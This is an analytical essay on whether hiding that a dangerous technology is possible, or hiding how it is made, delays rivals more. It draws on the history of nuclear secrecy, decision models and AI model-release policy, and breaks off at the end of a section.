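# Hiding that a dangerous technology is possible, or hiding how it is made: which delays its spread more

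## The two kinds of secret and what counts as delay

Sixteen hours after an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, President Harry Truman told the world what the weapon was. The White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945) gave its power (more than 20,000 tons of TNT), its cost (two billion dollars) and the size of the workforce at the peak of construction (125,000), but did not disclose "the technical processes of production". Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, also wrote in the War Department's *Statement of the Secretary of War* (1945) that security did not permit him to reveal "the exact methods by which the bombs are produced". It was now public knowledge that an atomic bomb works, but very few people knew how to make one.

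Anyone who develops a dangerous technology has two secrets to keep: that it works, and how to make it. People who want to slow the spread of such technologies disagree about which secret matters more. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought news of success revealed the most, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already well on the way to finding it. Others think the news does little to help a rival who still has years of engineering ahead. Some doubt that either kind of secrecy holds back a determined rival for long.

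### Possibility, method and route

A possibility secret is the hidden fact that a technology works or that someone can make it work. In the nuclear case, the basic physics of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, was public before the war. Truman said that scientists before 1939 accepted that releasing atomic energy was possible in theory but knew of no practical way to do it. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) essay on American nuclear secrecy, many Allied and German scientists believed that nobody could turn fission into a weapon, or at least that the attempt would take too many resources in wartime. The possibility secret was that a rich country could build a bomb within a few years at a price it could pay. This is why Shapin writes that with Hiroshima "the biggest secret was out".

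An AI laboratory holds a possibility secret when it has trained a system that can do something outsiders think is years away, and tells nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about capabilities (what AI can do at a given time, and how soon its makers expect more) from openness about science and source code, and a laboratory can be open about one without the other.

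A method secret is the designs, processes, data or code needed to make a technology, kept from people who may already know that it works. The nuclear example is the production processes that Truman withheld. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes an AI example, GPT-2, a family of text-writing models that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI called its policy staged release, which means publishing a model or its details in steps, with the riskier parts later. Structured access instead lets people use a model or dataset under controls without ever holding a copy of it.

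A route secret, the fact that one of several known approaches works or fails, falls between the secret that a technology is possible and the secret of how to make it. For example, a physicist in 1940 could suspect from theory that a heavier element made from uranium might serve in a bomb, but only experiment could settle it. Researchers under Glenn Seaborg discovered that element, plutonium, at the University of California that December and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details weren't published until after the war (Inference, 2021). Much of the route secret was then revealed on 12 August 1945, when the government issued Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which named the main production routes in its chapter titles. An AI route secret would be similar. Suppose researchers are debating five ways to train a better model, and one laboratory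 has tried all five and knows that only the fourth works. Hiding the four failures may help the laboratory as much as hiding the success.

A method can be kept secret to different degrees. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that an AI researcher can publish basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools. Someone with little skill gets more from a finished tool than from a paper, though they add that a paper without code often prompts other people to write the code. Part of a method may also be impossible to publish because it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from other people and cannot get from documents. Shapin connects it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's claim that nobody can derive knowing how to do a thing from knowing facts about it. If much of a technology depends on tacit knowledge, someone who stole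 every document would still have a lot to learn before they could make it.

### Idea, data and attention hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the vocabulary that most later writers on the subject use. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the hazard is only a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as Convergence Analysis points out. Bostrom divides these hazards partly by the form the information takes.

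A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that, "if disseminated, creates a risk, even without a data-rich detailed specification." Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it and succeed. Here, a demonstration is a public event that proves the technology works. It can be a test, a use in war or a product on sale.

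Data hazards correspond closely to method secrets, but idea hazards correspond only loosely to possibility secrets, because someone can have an idea without knowing that it works. Many physicists had the idea of a fission bomb by 1940, and Hiroshima later gave them proof that it worked. Such proof matters most to the people who control budgets and have heard many ideas.

Bostrom's attention hazard covers information that is already public. Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is "known", because it shortens an adversary's search through countless ways to do harm. Secrecy can also draw attention. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable, and Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which managed nuclear secrets after the war, faced this problem with popular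 articles on bomb-making. Censoring an article would confirm that it contained real secrets, so, according to Shapin, the Commission's standard reply became "no comment". In 1979 the government instead went to court to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance. It eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* includes among its puzzles whether the government had by then leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

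### Why nobody can hide possibility alone

A developer can reveal both that a technology is possible and how it is made, hide both, or hide only the method. It cannot hide only the possibility, because a complete and tested method is proof that the technology works, and anyone who reads it and has the means can check.

A near-exception is a developer who lets untested methods circulate, or leaves several candidate methods in the open literature without revealing which succeeded. That developer still has a route secret, because the test result is part of the method.

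Hiding that a technology is possible also means hiding how it is made, so a developer chooses between hiding both and hiding only the methods. The question is therefore how much extra time hiding the possibility adds, and what the developer gives up to gain it. A government that has kept both secrets can announce its success and go on guarding the methods, but once the possibility is known, as it was after Hiroshima, no government can make it secret again.

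Hiding a possibility has considerable drawbacks. It usually means hiding the whole project, since outsiders who learn that a large secret project exists can start to guess its aim. It also means forgoing most of the technology's uses. A company cannot sell a product while denying that it exists, and a government cannot frighten an enemy into surrender with a weapon the enemy has never heard of. Truman used his announcement of the atomic bomb to threaten Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air".

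Hiding that a technology is possible also weakens oversight. According to Shapin, as the bomb neared completion the project's director counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of it, and Truman learned the secret only when he became president. Bostrom argues that if outsiders can see what AI systems are capable of, societies can plan, governments can tell when they need to step in, and forecasts of the risks improve. He adds that these benefits require openness about capabilities and plans, but not about technical details. If he is right, a developer who hides only the methods can keep most of the benefits of public foresight, while one who hides the possibility gives them up. However, he also notes that in some models openness about capabilities makes a race between developers worse.

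### Delay as a later start and a longer project

Delay is the extra time before a rival has the technology, compared with what would have happened without the secret. It has two parts. If a rival would have started at time *s*₀ and taken *d*₀ years without the secret, and with it starts at *s*₁ and takes *d*₁ years, then

delay = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*d*₁ − *d*₀).

The first bracket is how much later the rival starts, and the second is how much longer its project takes. A possibility secret mainly delays the start, because a finance minister who believes a bomb is impossible will not pay for one. It also lengthens the project somewhat, because a team that is unsure whether its goal is reachable gets less money and is quicker to give up after a failure. A method secret mainly lengthens the project, since the rival has to work out for itself what the first developer already knows. It can also delay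 the start if the work looks too expensive to begin. A route secret lengthens the project by leaving the rival to explore dead ends, and it can delay the start when the only approaches the rival knows of look hopeless.

Some invented numbers show how the parts combine.

| What the rival knows | Starts after | Project takes | Has the technology after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility and method | 0 years | 3 years | 3 years |
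| Possibility only | 0 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Neither | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |

Here, hiding the method alone adds two years of delay. Hiding the possibility as well adds five more, four of them from the late start. If the rival has its own reasons to believe the technology is possible and begins at once, the last row becomes 0 + 6 = 6, and hiding the possibility adds only one year. The delay from hiding the possibility therefore depends mostly on whether the rival was waiting for proof. Truman said that by 1942 his government knew the Germans were "working feverishly" on atomic energy for war. If so, they had started from the published physics, and American silence about the bomb could not have delayed their start.

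The sum doesn't work for a rival who would never start without proof that the technology is possible, because the delay then has no end. It makes more sense to ask how likely the rival is to try at all. Bostrom puts it this way when he writes that a demonstration can raise the likelihood of imitation.

Secrecy also achieves nothing against someone who would learn the secret anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Even if a researcher does not publish, a would-be attacker may discover the knowledge independently, get it from other attackers, or read it when a different group publishes. (They would leave other groups' publications out of the decision and have researchers ask instead what rule they would want the whole field to follow.) They conclude that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover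 it. An estimate of delay therefore applies only to a particular rival, since the same secret might delay a great power by a few months and stop a small group permanently.

### What each kind of project needs

How much a method secret can delay a project depends on what else the project needs. A bomb project needs fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that undergoes the explosive reaction), a design that sets off the reaction, and large-scale industry. Truman reported two great plants, many smaller works, and over 65,000 people still operating the plants in August 1945. Even a rival with a perfect blueprint would have to build the plants. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, the physics was relatively simple, and the real difficulty lay in chemistry, metallurgy, mining and engineering. Shapin quotes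 the historian Alex Wellerstein's observation that facts and plans are easy to transmit and easy to conceal, while thousands of tons of uranium ore are neither.

An AI project needs compute (the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips), training data, algorithms, and skilled people to combine them. Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms and source code, the main remaining difference between developers would be their access to compute and data. He also noted that staff and interns carry ideas with them when they move between laboratories.

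In these respects the two kinds of project look alike, since both need knowledge and something expensive and physical. But a thief who copies a bomb design must still find the fissile material to make a bomb, while copying a model's weights yields the finished model. The compute, data and years of skilled work have already gone into the weights, so the thief needs only enough chips to run them, normally far fewer than training took. Such a leak can cut the length of a rival's project to almost nothing.

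## The case for hiding that a technology is possible

### Nature as a cipher

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish. Without knowing this, a codebreaker can spend weeks on a message that means nothing, and people who send secret messages exploit this by mixing in meaningless strings of characters. He thought that scientists studying nature are in the same position, so the "largest single item of information" that anyone could release about atomic explosives was that they exist.

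Wiener added that knowing an answer exists changes a scientist's whole attitude to the problem and takes him "some fifty per cent of his way" to the answer. He concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb was possible, and that the country had given it away to every potential enemy. He expected any other country that knew this to need "merely a few years", because so many places had able scientists and good laboratories.

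Wiener gave no data for the fifty per cent figure and did not explain whether he meant half the time, half the money or half the ideas a researcher has to try. The share must also vary widely between cases. Physicists worked out in the 1930s that fusion powers the stars, and hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s showed that people could set it off too, but decades of further work did not produce a commercial fusion power station. Knowing that something exists helps a rival most when it closely resembles what the rival wants to build.

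Wiener estimated only one delay from his own experience, and it came from hiding a method. During the war, an integral equation he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each solved the equation separately, and he put the lost time at six months to a year, "and probably considerably more". He told this story as an argument against secrecy, which he generally opposed. He thought every scientific secret would spread in time, and that "a decade is a long time" in such matters. So Wiener supports only the narrow claim that if any secrecy about the bomb could have worked, it was secrecy about its possibility.

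### Brodie on weapons nobody has heard of

The American strategist Bernard Brodie, who edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) and wrote its chapter on war in the atomic age, reached a similar view within months of Hiroshima. In a draft from February 1946, he called it an axiom of the armed services that the only real way to keep a device secret is to hide its existence. By that standard, the basis for keeping the atomic bomb secret disappeared on 6 August 1945. The Americans had taken two and a half years to build the bomb without being certain of success, and Brodie thought it smug to suppose that another great nation would need twenty or thirty years once it knew a bomb could be built. He expected powers other than Britain and Canada to be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years, whatever secrets the United States kept.

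In a later article, *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, Brodie wrote that a government hiding a complicated new weapon may have four aims: to avoid prompting an enemy to copy it, to keep it difficult to copy, to conceal how the government plans to fight, and to catch the enemy unprepared. News that the weapon exists damages all of these aims except keeping it difficult to copy. Hiroshima was his extreme example. After it, he wrote, secrecy could do little except delay the first Soviet bomb and help keep Soviet bombs and production methods less efficient than American ones.

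Brodie claimed that a weapon's existence is often the most important secret about it, but he was counting the value of surprise and concealed war plans as well as the delay to a rival's first bomb. A strategist may consider that delay a small part of the secret's value, but it is what matters to someone who mainly wants to slow the weapon's spread. Brodie's claim therefore does not settle whether hiding a weapon's existence or hiding how it is made delays a rival more.

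Brodie's article also describes a case in which other armies already knew that the weapon worked. The French army adopted the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in 1869, a year before its war with Prussia. A Belgian had designed the gun, and staff officers from several armies, including the Prussian, had inspected it in Brussels. The French still tried to hide that they were building it in large numbers. Brodie surmised that they were hiding their plan to rely on it heavily, since they must have realised that other armies knew the design. Prussia could have learned from the French order that a serious army thought the gun worth buying in bulk.

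The Americans gave up much of the benefit of the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it passes close to its target, in order to keep it secret. The fuze was very effective against aircraft, but for almost two years they allowed only ships at sea to fire it, where an enemy could not recover the shells. Their land artillery did not use it until December 1944. Brodie thought this sacrifice was probably justified, given what the Germans might have done to Allied bombers if they had learned the secret earlier.

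### Three ways that proof helps a rival

Wiener wrote about the scientist's attitude, and Brodie mostly about governments. Together they describe three effects of proving that a technology is possible, which a developer should consider separately. Proof leads sponsors to fund the work, keeps researchers from giving up, and rules out impossibility as an explanation for their failures.

Brodie's article describes a sponsor who waited for proof. At the turn of the twentieth century Grand Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, refused to adopt the submarine, partly because he thought that richer states such as Britain and France should be the ones to waste money on experiments. At one point six other navies had about two hundred submarines between them and Germany had none. Tirpitz finally approved a purchase in 1905, after the German firm Krupp had built submarines for Russia that proved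 to have real fighting value. That proof started the German programme, and its first model matched the best of its day. Germany caught up so quickly because governments and arms makers of that period published and sold their designs freely.

Sponsors can also ignore proof. In 1864, when Austria and Prussia fought as allies against Denmark, the Austrians saw Prussian soldiers using a rifle that they could load while lying down. The Austrians did not adopt it, and two years later it helped the Prussians defeat them.

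Some experimental evidence supports the claim that proof stops researchers from giving up. In *Giving up problem solving*, the psychologists Payne and Duggan gave people water jar puzzles, which involve measuring out a set amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. They told participants how likely a puzzle was to be solvable, then gave them unsolvable ones. People worked longer before giving up when they had been told that a solution was more likely. This is the change of attitude that Wiener described, but laboratory puzzles are very different from weapons programmes, and the extra persistence in these experiments could not lead to a solution.

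Proof that a technology is possible also helps a team interpret its failures. When an experiment fails, either the team has made a mistake or the technology is impossible. Once someone else has succeeded, the team knows it made a mistake. For example, a physicist who calculates that a bomb would need an absurd amount of uranium has reason to check the calculation once someone has built a bomb. This kind of help doesn't show the physicist where the mistake is, and it is no use to a country with nobody working on the problem.

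For any of this to happen, people have to believe the proof. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain recounts in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that they had run a single experiment and had not verified it, because they feared that an Italian team would get there first. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. Most of them failed, researchers came to doubt the original result, and work on the subject tapered off.

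### When proof changes a rival's decision

A small invented example shows when hiding the possibility is worth more than hiding the methods. Let *p* be the rival's belief that the technology works, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *V* be the value it puts on having the technology and *C* the cost of trying. The rival starts if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *V* = 50 and *C* = 10, so the rival needs a belief above 10/50, or 0.2. Its project takes six years if it has to work out the methods itself and four if it has them. The leader succeeds in year 0 and can either demonstrate the technology at once or hide everything for five years before demonstrating it.

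A sceptical rival with *p* = 0.05 expects the attempt to be worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than the cost of 10, so it does not start. A demonstration raises *p* to 1 and the expected value to 50, so the rival begins immediately. A confident rival with *p* = 0.4 expects a value of 20 and needs no demonstration. Suppose it starts work in year 0.

| What the leader does | Sceptical rival has the technology in | Confident rival has the technology in |
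|---|---|---|
| Hides everything for five years, then demonstrates but keeps the methods | Year 11 | Year 6 |
| Demonstrates at once but keeps the methods | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Demonstrates at once and releases the methods | Year 4 | Year 4 |

Hiding the possibility for five years delays the sceptic by five years, while hiding the methods delays it by two. Hiding the possibility does not delay the confident rival, because proof that the technology is possible would not change what it does. Only learning the methods could save it time. Which secret delays the technology's spread more therefore depends on what rivals already believe.

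A leader rarely knows what its rivals believe. If it thinks a rival is a sceptic with probability *q*, five years of silence delays that rival by 5*q* years on average. This is longer than the two-year delay from hiding the methods only if *q* is above 0.4 and the leader can keep quiet for all five years. The calculation changes with many rivals, because one public demonstration convinces every sceptic at once, while a stolen method at first helps only the thief.

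The inequality also implies that some rivals will not try to build the technology even with proof that it is possible. If the attempt costs 60 and the technology is worth 50 to a rival, that rival will stay out even when *p* = 1. Hiding the possibility works only on rivals that would find the attempt worth its cost if they were sure of success, but are not yet sure enough.

A demonstration can raise *V* as well as *p*. In the example above, a rival with *p* = 0.15 would stay out, since 0.15 × 50 is only 7.5. If it sees the technology used and decides it would be worth 80, the expected value rises to 12 and the rival starts, even though *p* hasn't changed. The French had reason to fear that news of their machine-gun order would have this effect, because the Prussians already knew that the gun worked but not how much another army thought it was worth.

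### Learning from a competitor's success

Choi's (1991) *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* models a similar problem in commercial research, where firms race to make a discovery without knowing how hard it is. When a competitor completes an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it has fallen behind, but also that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi sums up this second lesson as "If you can do that, why not me?" The firm may then speed up, whereas in earlier models a firm that fell behind slowed down or dropped out. Hussain explains that the firm may speed up because the leader has shown that something the firm had thought impossible can be done. Choi offers this effect as a possible reason why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

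Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, showed that as time passes without a discovery, firms grow more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. The confident rival in the example may therefore lose its confidence.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) models a player who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may be worthless, and gives a formula for how quickly the player loses confidence in the risky option. If the risky option is good, work on it produces breakthroughs at an average rate of λ per year. Each year of work without a breakthrough multiplies the odds that the option is good by *e*^(−λ), and a single breakthrough makes the player certain that it is good.

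Suppose the confident rival's project runs this way, with λ = 0.3, instead of taking a fixed six years. Its belief starts at 0.40 and falls to 0.33 after one year without a breakthrough, then to 0.27, 0.21 and 0.17 over the next three years. If it still needs a belief above 0.2 to continue, it gives up early in the fourth year. A demonstration before then would keep it going. Hiding the possibility can therefore delay even a rival that has already started, if that rival goes long enough without a breakthrough.

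But 0.2 is too strict a threshold for a rival that can try for a while and stop whenever it likes, because early work also shows whether it is worth carrying on. In the same model, a player working alone should stop only when its belief falls to

*p*\* = μ*s* / [(μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*],

where *s* is the yearly payoff from the safe option, *g* is the expected yearly payoff from a good risky one, and μ is the player's yearly discount rate divided by λ. With *s* = 10, *g* = 50 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is about 0.06. The confident rival would now carry on for almost eight years without a breakthrough, and the sceptic, at 0.05, only just stays out. So hiding the possibility achieves less when a rival can explore the technology cheaply in small steps, and more when the rival has to commit to something like a huge plant before it learns anything.

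The models also cover players who can watch each other. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) found that these players experiment too little for their common good, because each would rather let someone else run the experiments. Tirpitz's policy on submarines was much the same. If a leader hides its results, rivals can't learn from them and may run more experiments of their own, even though the secrecy might seem to discourage them further.

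*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who take turns choosing whether to experiment, and who see each other's choices but not the outcomes. A player who sees the other carry on can't tell whether it has succeeded or is just persevering, and so stays optimistic for longer. Each also has a reason to keep experimenting to look successful, because that encourages the other to do more of the experimenting. The players always experiment at least as much as they would if the outcomes were public. When they do not randomise their choices and nobody succeeds, they run between one and two times the number of experiments that would be best for them jointly. This suggests that a weapons developer who hides its results but leaves the project visible could encourage the rivals it wants to deter. Unlike enemies, though, the players in this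 model are not hurt by each other's success.

Firms in a race may have reasons to announce a success as well as to hide it. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) models a two-stage race in which firms are unsure of their competitor's type and of whether the project is feasible. A firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough, and otherwise hides it. One plausible reason is that announcing an early success makes the firm look formidable, while announcing a late one mostly shows discouraged competitors that the project is feasible.

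These models assume that belief drives spending, but none measures how strongly it did so in a real weapons programme. They also differ on whether the effect is sudden or gradual. My example has a threshold, so proof makes no difference to a rival already above it. In Hussain's working-paper model, a firm's research effort equals its belief that the innovation is possible multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain. Under that rule, raising belief to 1 would multiply effort by two and a half for the confident rival, who starts at 0.4, and by twenty for the sceptic, who starts at 0.05. Proof could then help the confident rival too, if more effort speeds up its project.

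### The objection that belief builds no factories

A government that is certain a bomb will work still has to build one. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, argued that the difficulties other nations still faced were mainly in engineering.

Brodie argued that a government convinced of success can gather the people and money it needs. A country with fewer engineers than the United States could still assign as many to the bomb as the job required. Before the war, the Japanese set out to build a superb torpedo and succeeded by concentrating on it, while accepting worse versions of practically every other naval weapon. Brodie also did not think the cost would deter a great power from acquiring such a powerful weapon.

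Brodie also argued that uncertainty had made the American project much more expensive. The Americans pursued five processes for making fissile material at once, in case some failed, and designed the huge plutonium plant at Hanford using what they could learn from half a milligram of the element. He estimated that a follower could match American production for less than half the cost, chiefly by choosing one process. But he assumed that the follower had read Smyth's official history. Much of the saving would therefore come from learning how the Americans had made the material, and a follower could not tell from the explosion at Hiroshima which of the five processes was best to copy.

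A rival that is waiting for proof has not begun to build, so each year that the leader keeps the possibility secret also delays the rival's factories by a year. The objection is right about how long construction takes, and proof does little to shorten it. A rival already building its plants also gains little from more confidence. The objection is strongest for countries that could not afford the plants even if they were certain of success.

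## The case for hiding how it is made

General Groves expected the bomb to be hard to copy, even for a country that had seen it work. At a public meeting in Washington in December 1945, he called it a problem for "our grandchildren". Almost all the scientists who had worked on the bomb disagreed, and when someone pointed this out, he answered that they did not understand the problem. He thought the remaining difficulties were in engineering, where the Americans had far more skilled people and better industrial laboratories, even though the Soviet Union might have first-rate scientists.

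If Groves was right, the secrets worth keeping were processes and designs. A competent foreign physicist could repeat an American measurement, so hiding the result would only cause a delay. Producing fissile material in quantity and designing the bomb were much harder, and by early 1946 people who discussed the subject generally regarded the details of both as the critical secrets.

However, slow engineering alone does not justify secrecy. A country short of machine shops and chemical engineers will struggle even with the American plans.

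### What the Smyth Report released

Groves started preparing in early 1944 for the world to learn of the bomb. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, officials thought that releasing some information would make the rest easier to keep secret. That April, Groves commissioned a history of the project from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist already working on the project. The government published this official history, known as the Smyth Report, six days after Hiroshima.

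Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on rules for what the report could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to meet one of four conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, given that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
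- a group of fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Under the last condition, Smyth could publish a fact if hiding it would delay a small team by no more than a year. The condition about deduction takes Hiroshima into account. Once the bombing had proved that a bomb was possible, Smyth and Tolman saw no point in guarding anything that a good scientist could infer from that proof.

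Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, uses Smyth's letters to show what was cut from the chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Smyth planned to write freely and cut the secrets afterwards. The chapter kept the basic nuclear physics but lost the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and the work on the weapon itself, including everything about the design used at Nagasaki. Groves reasoned that an average scientist would find this work extremely difficult without supplies he could not get. Smyth admitted to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, that he was not entirely clear how to apply this test. The final report has two paragraphs on the plutonium plant at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

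The report also let the project's staff know that they could freely discuss anything in it. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more without authorisation with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, explains that thousands of people were returning to normal life and might have said too much without a clear rule about what was secret. Groves also had Smyth name more of the participants, because he feared that people who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed by the report but came to accept that publishing it might help protect "the really essential facts". More recently, the physicist Frank von Hippel defended the report in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, after a magazine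 article called it a misinformation coup.

Groves let the report reveal which methods of producing fissile material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought rivals could learn this too easily from the newspapers. Some critics at the time thought the general picture needed hiding more than the details, because it showed the way to a bomb and anyone who started work would discover the details. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, later called the information "invaluable" to any country starting atomic work, since nothing helps wide-ranging research more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks.

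### Its readers in the Soviet Union

The Soviets had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies the following January. Scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project consulted it when they got stuck. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls having the report for two nights in a labour camp and later lecturing on it to fellow prisoners in Moscow. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeyev-Ressovsky, had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, but could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. If the story is accurate, it suggests that Smyth and Tolman were right about how much a good scientist could deduce.

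The first American edition, of about a thousand copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Groves considered this a borderline secret and had the sentence removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the deleted sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail and that the secret was certainly lost.

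This looks like an attention hazard, in which the deletion itself pointed Soviet readers to an important fact, but the evidence for that is weaker than the story suggests. The Russian text shows that somebody used both editions, but not that the deletion taught Soviet engineers anything they would otherwise have missed or saved them time. The translators may have begun with the August edition and kept the sentence. The Americans were also careless about hiding the sentence, since the British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint of 1947 both included it.

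Soviet intelligence had much more than the Smyth Report. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the Soviet department for atomic espionage after the war. He found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents. The Soviet project is therefore a good test of how much stolen documents help without the people who wrote them.

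### Documents without the people

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that documents do not contain everything a bomb-maker needs to know. If the nuclear powers stopped designing weapons for perhaps two generations and nobody trained successors, the tacit knowledge might disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it. They studied the history of Los Alamos, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, and compared the programmes of later nuclear states. MacKenzie reprinted the paper with light editing in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

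Excellent physicists badly underestimated the work that Los Alamos would have to do. By early 1943 they had the idea of the bomb and much of the physics. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. Oppenheimer had guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much of it came from practical tasks that had looked simple. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill had turned out to be just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

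Nuclear weapons designers said in interviews that even the best computer models only approximate what happens in a weapon. They filled the gap with judgement, which they had acquired by working beside experienced designers and seeing test results. Even deciding whether two weapons built to the same design were really the same could require a designer's judgement.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led Soviet bomb design, received the documents in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. They tested their copy four years after receiving the documents. According to Khariton, Soviet scientists and engineers still had to do "all the same calculations and experiments".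 Officials wondered why he needed the 70 people he requested for his design centre, but he eventually needed many times that number.

Besides documents, the British had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped to write a manual for the American bomb from memory. But these scientists had worked on only some parts of the bomb, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". In 1944 British planners expected their atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British eventually had to change the American design. US officials claimed that Pakistan later received a complete, successfully tested design from China, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it.

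The dates that MacKenzie gives allow a rough comparison of the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact with an earlier successful design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
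| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No sign of it |

Every country that followed the Americans took longer to build a bomb, even with stolen plans or former Los Alamos staff. But these times include the time spent building plants to make fissile material, and none of the followers had America's resources. The British took a year longer than the Soviets despite having both former Los Alamos staff and the manual, which would be odd if missing skill were the main cause of delay. One explanation is that Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while the British project had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. Accounts of work inside the laboratories are better evidence than these times, because they describe problems that a full set of plans was supposed to have solved.

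Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that materials and written instructions were not enough, and that success also depended on experienced teams and on managers who let them stay together and share what they knew. By her account, secrecy within a programme can slow its progress by hindering that sharing.

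### How far the argument goes

A feasible design for a nuclear bomb is only a start, because someone must still manufacture the bomb, and that is where Khariton's scientists and the British had so much trouble. Many scholars nevertheless think that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and MacKenzie quotes a group of American defence experts who compared its discovery to that of fire. Undergraduates at Princeton and MIT have reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents, but they did not have to manufacture anything. A US weapons laboratory's Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s also tested whether people could design a bomb from unclassified documents.

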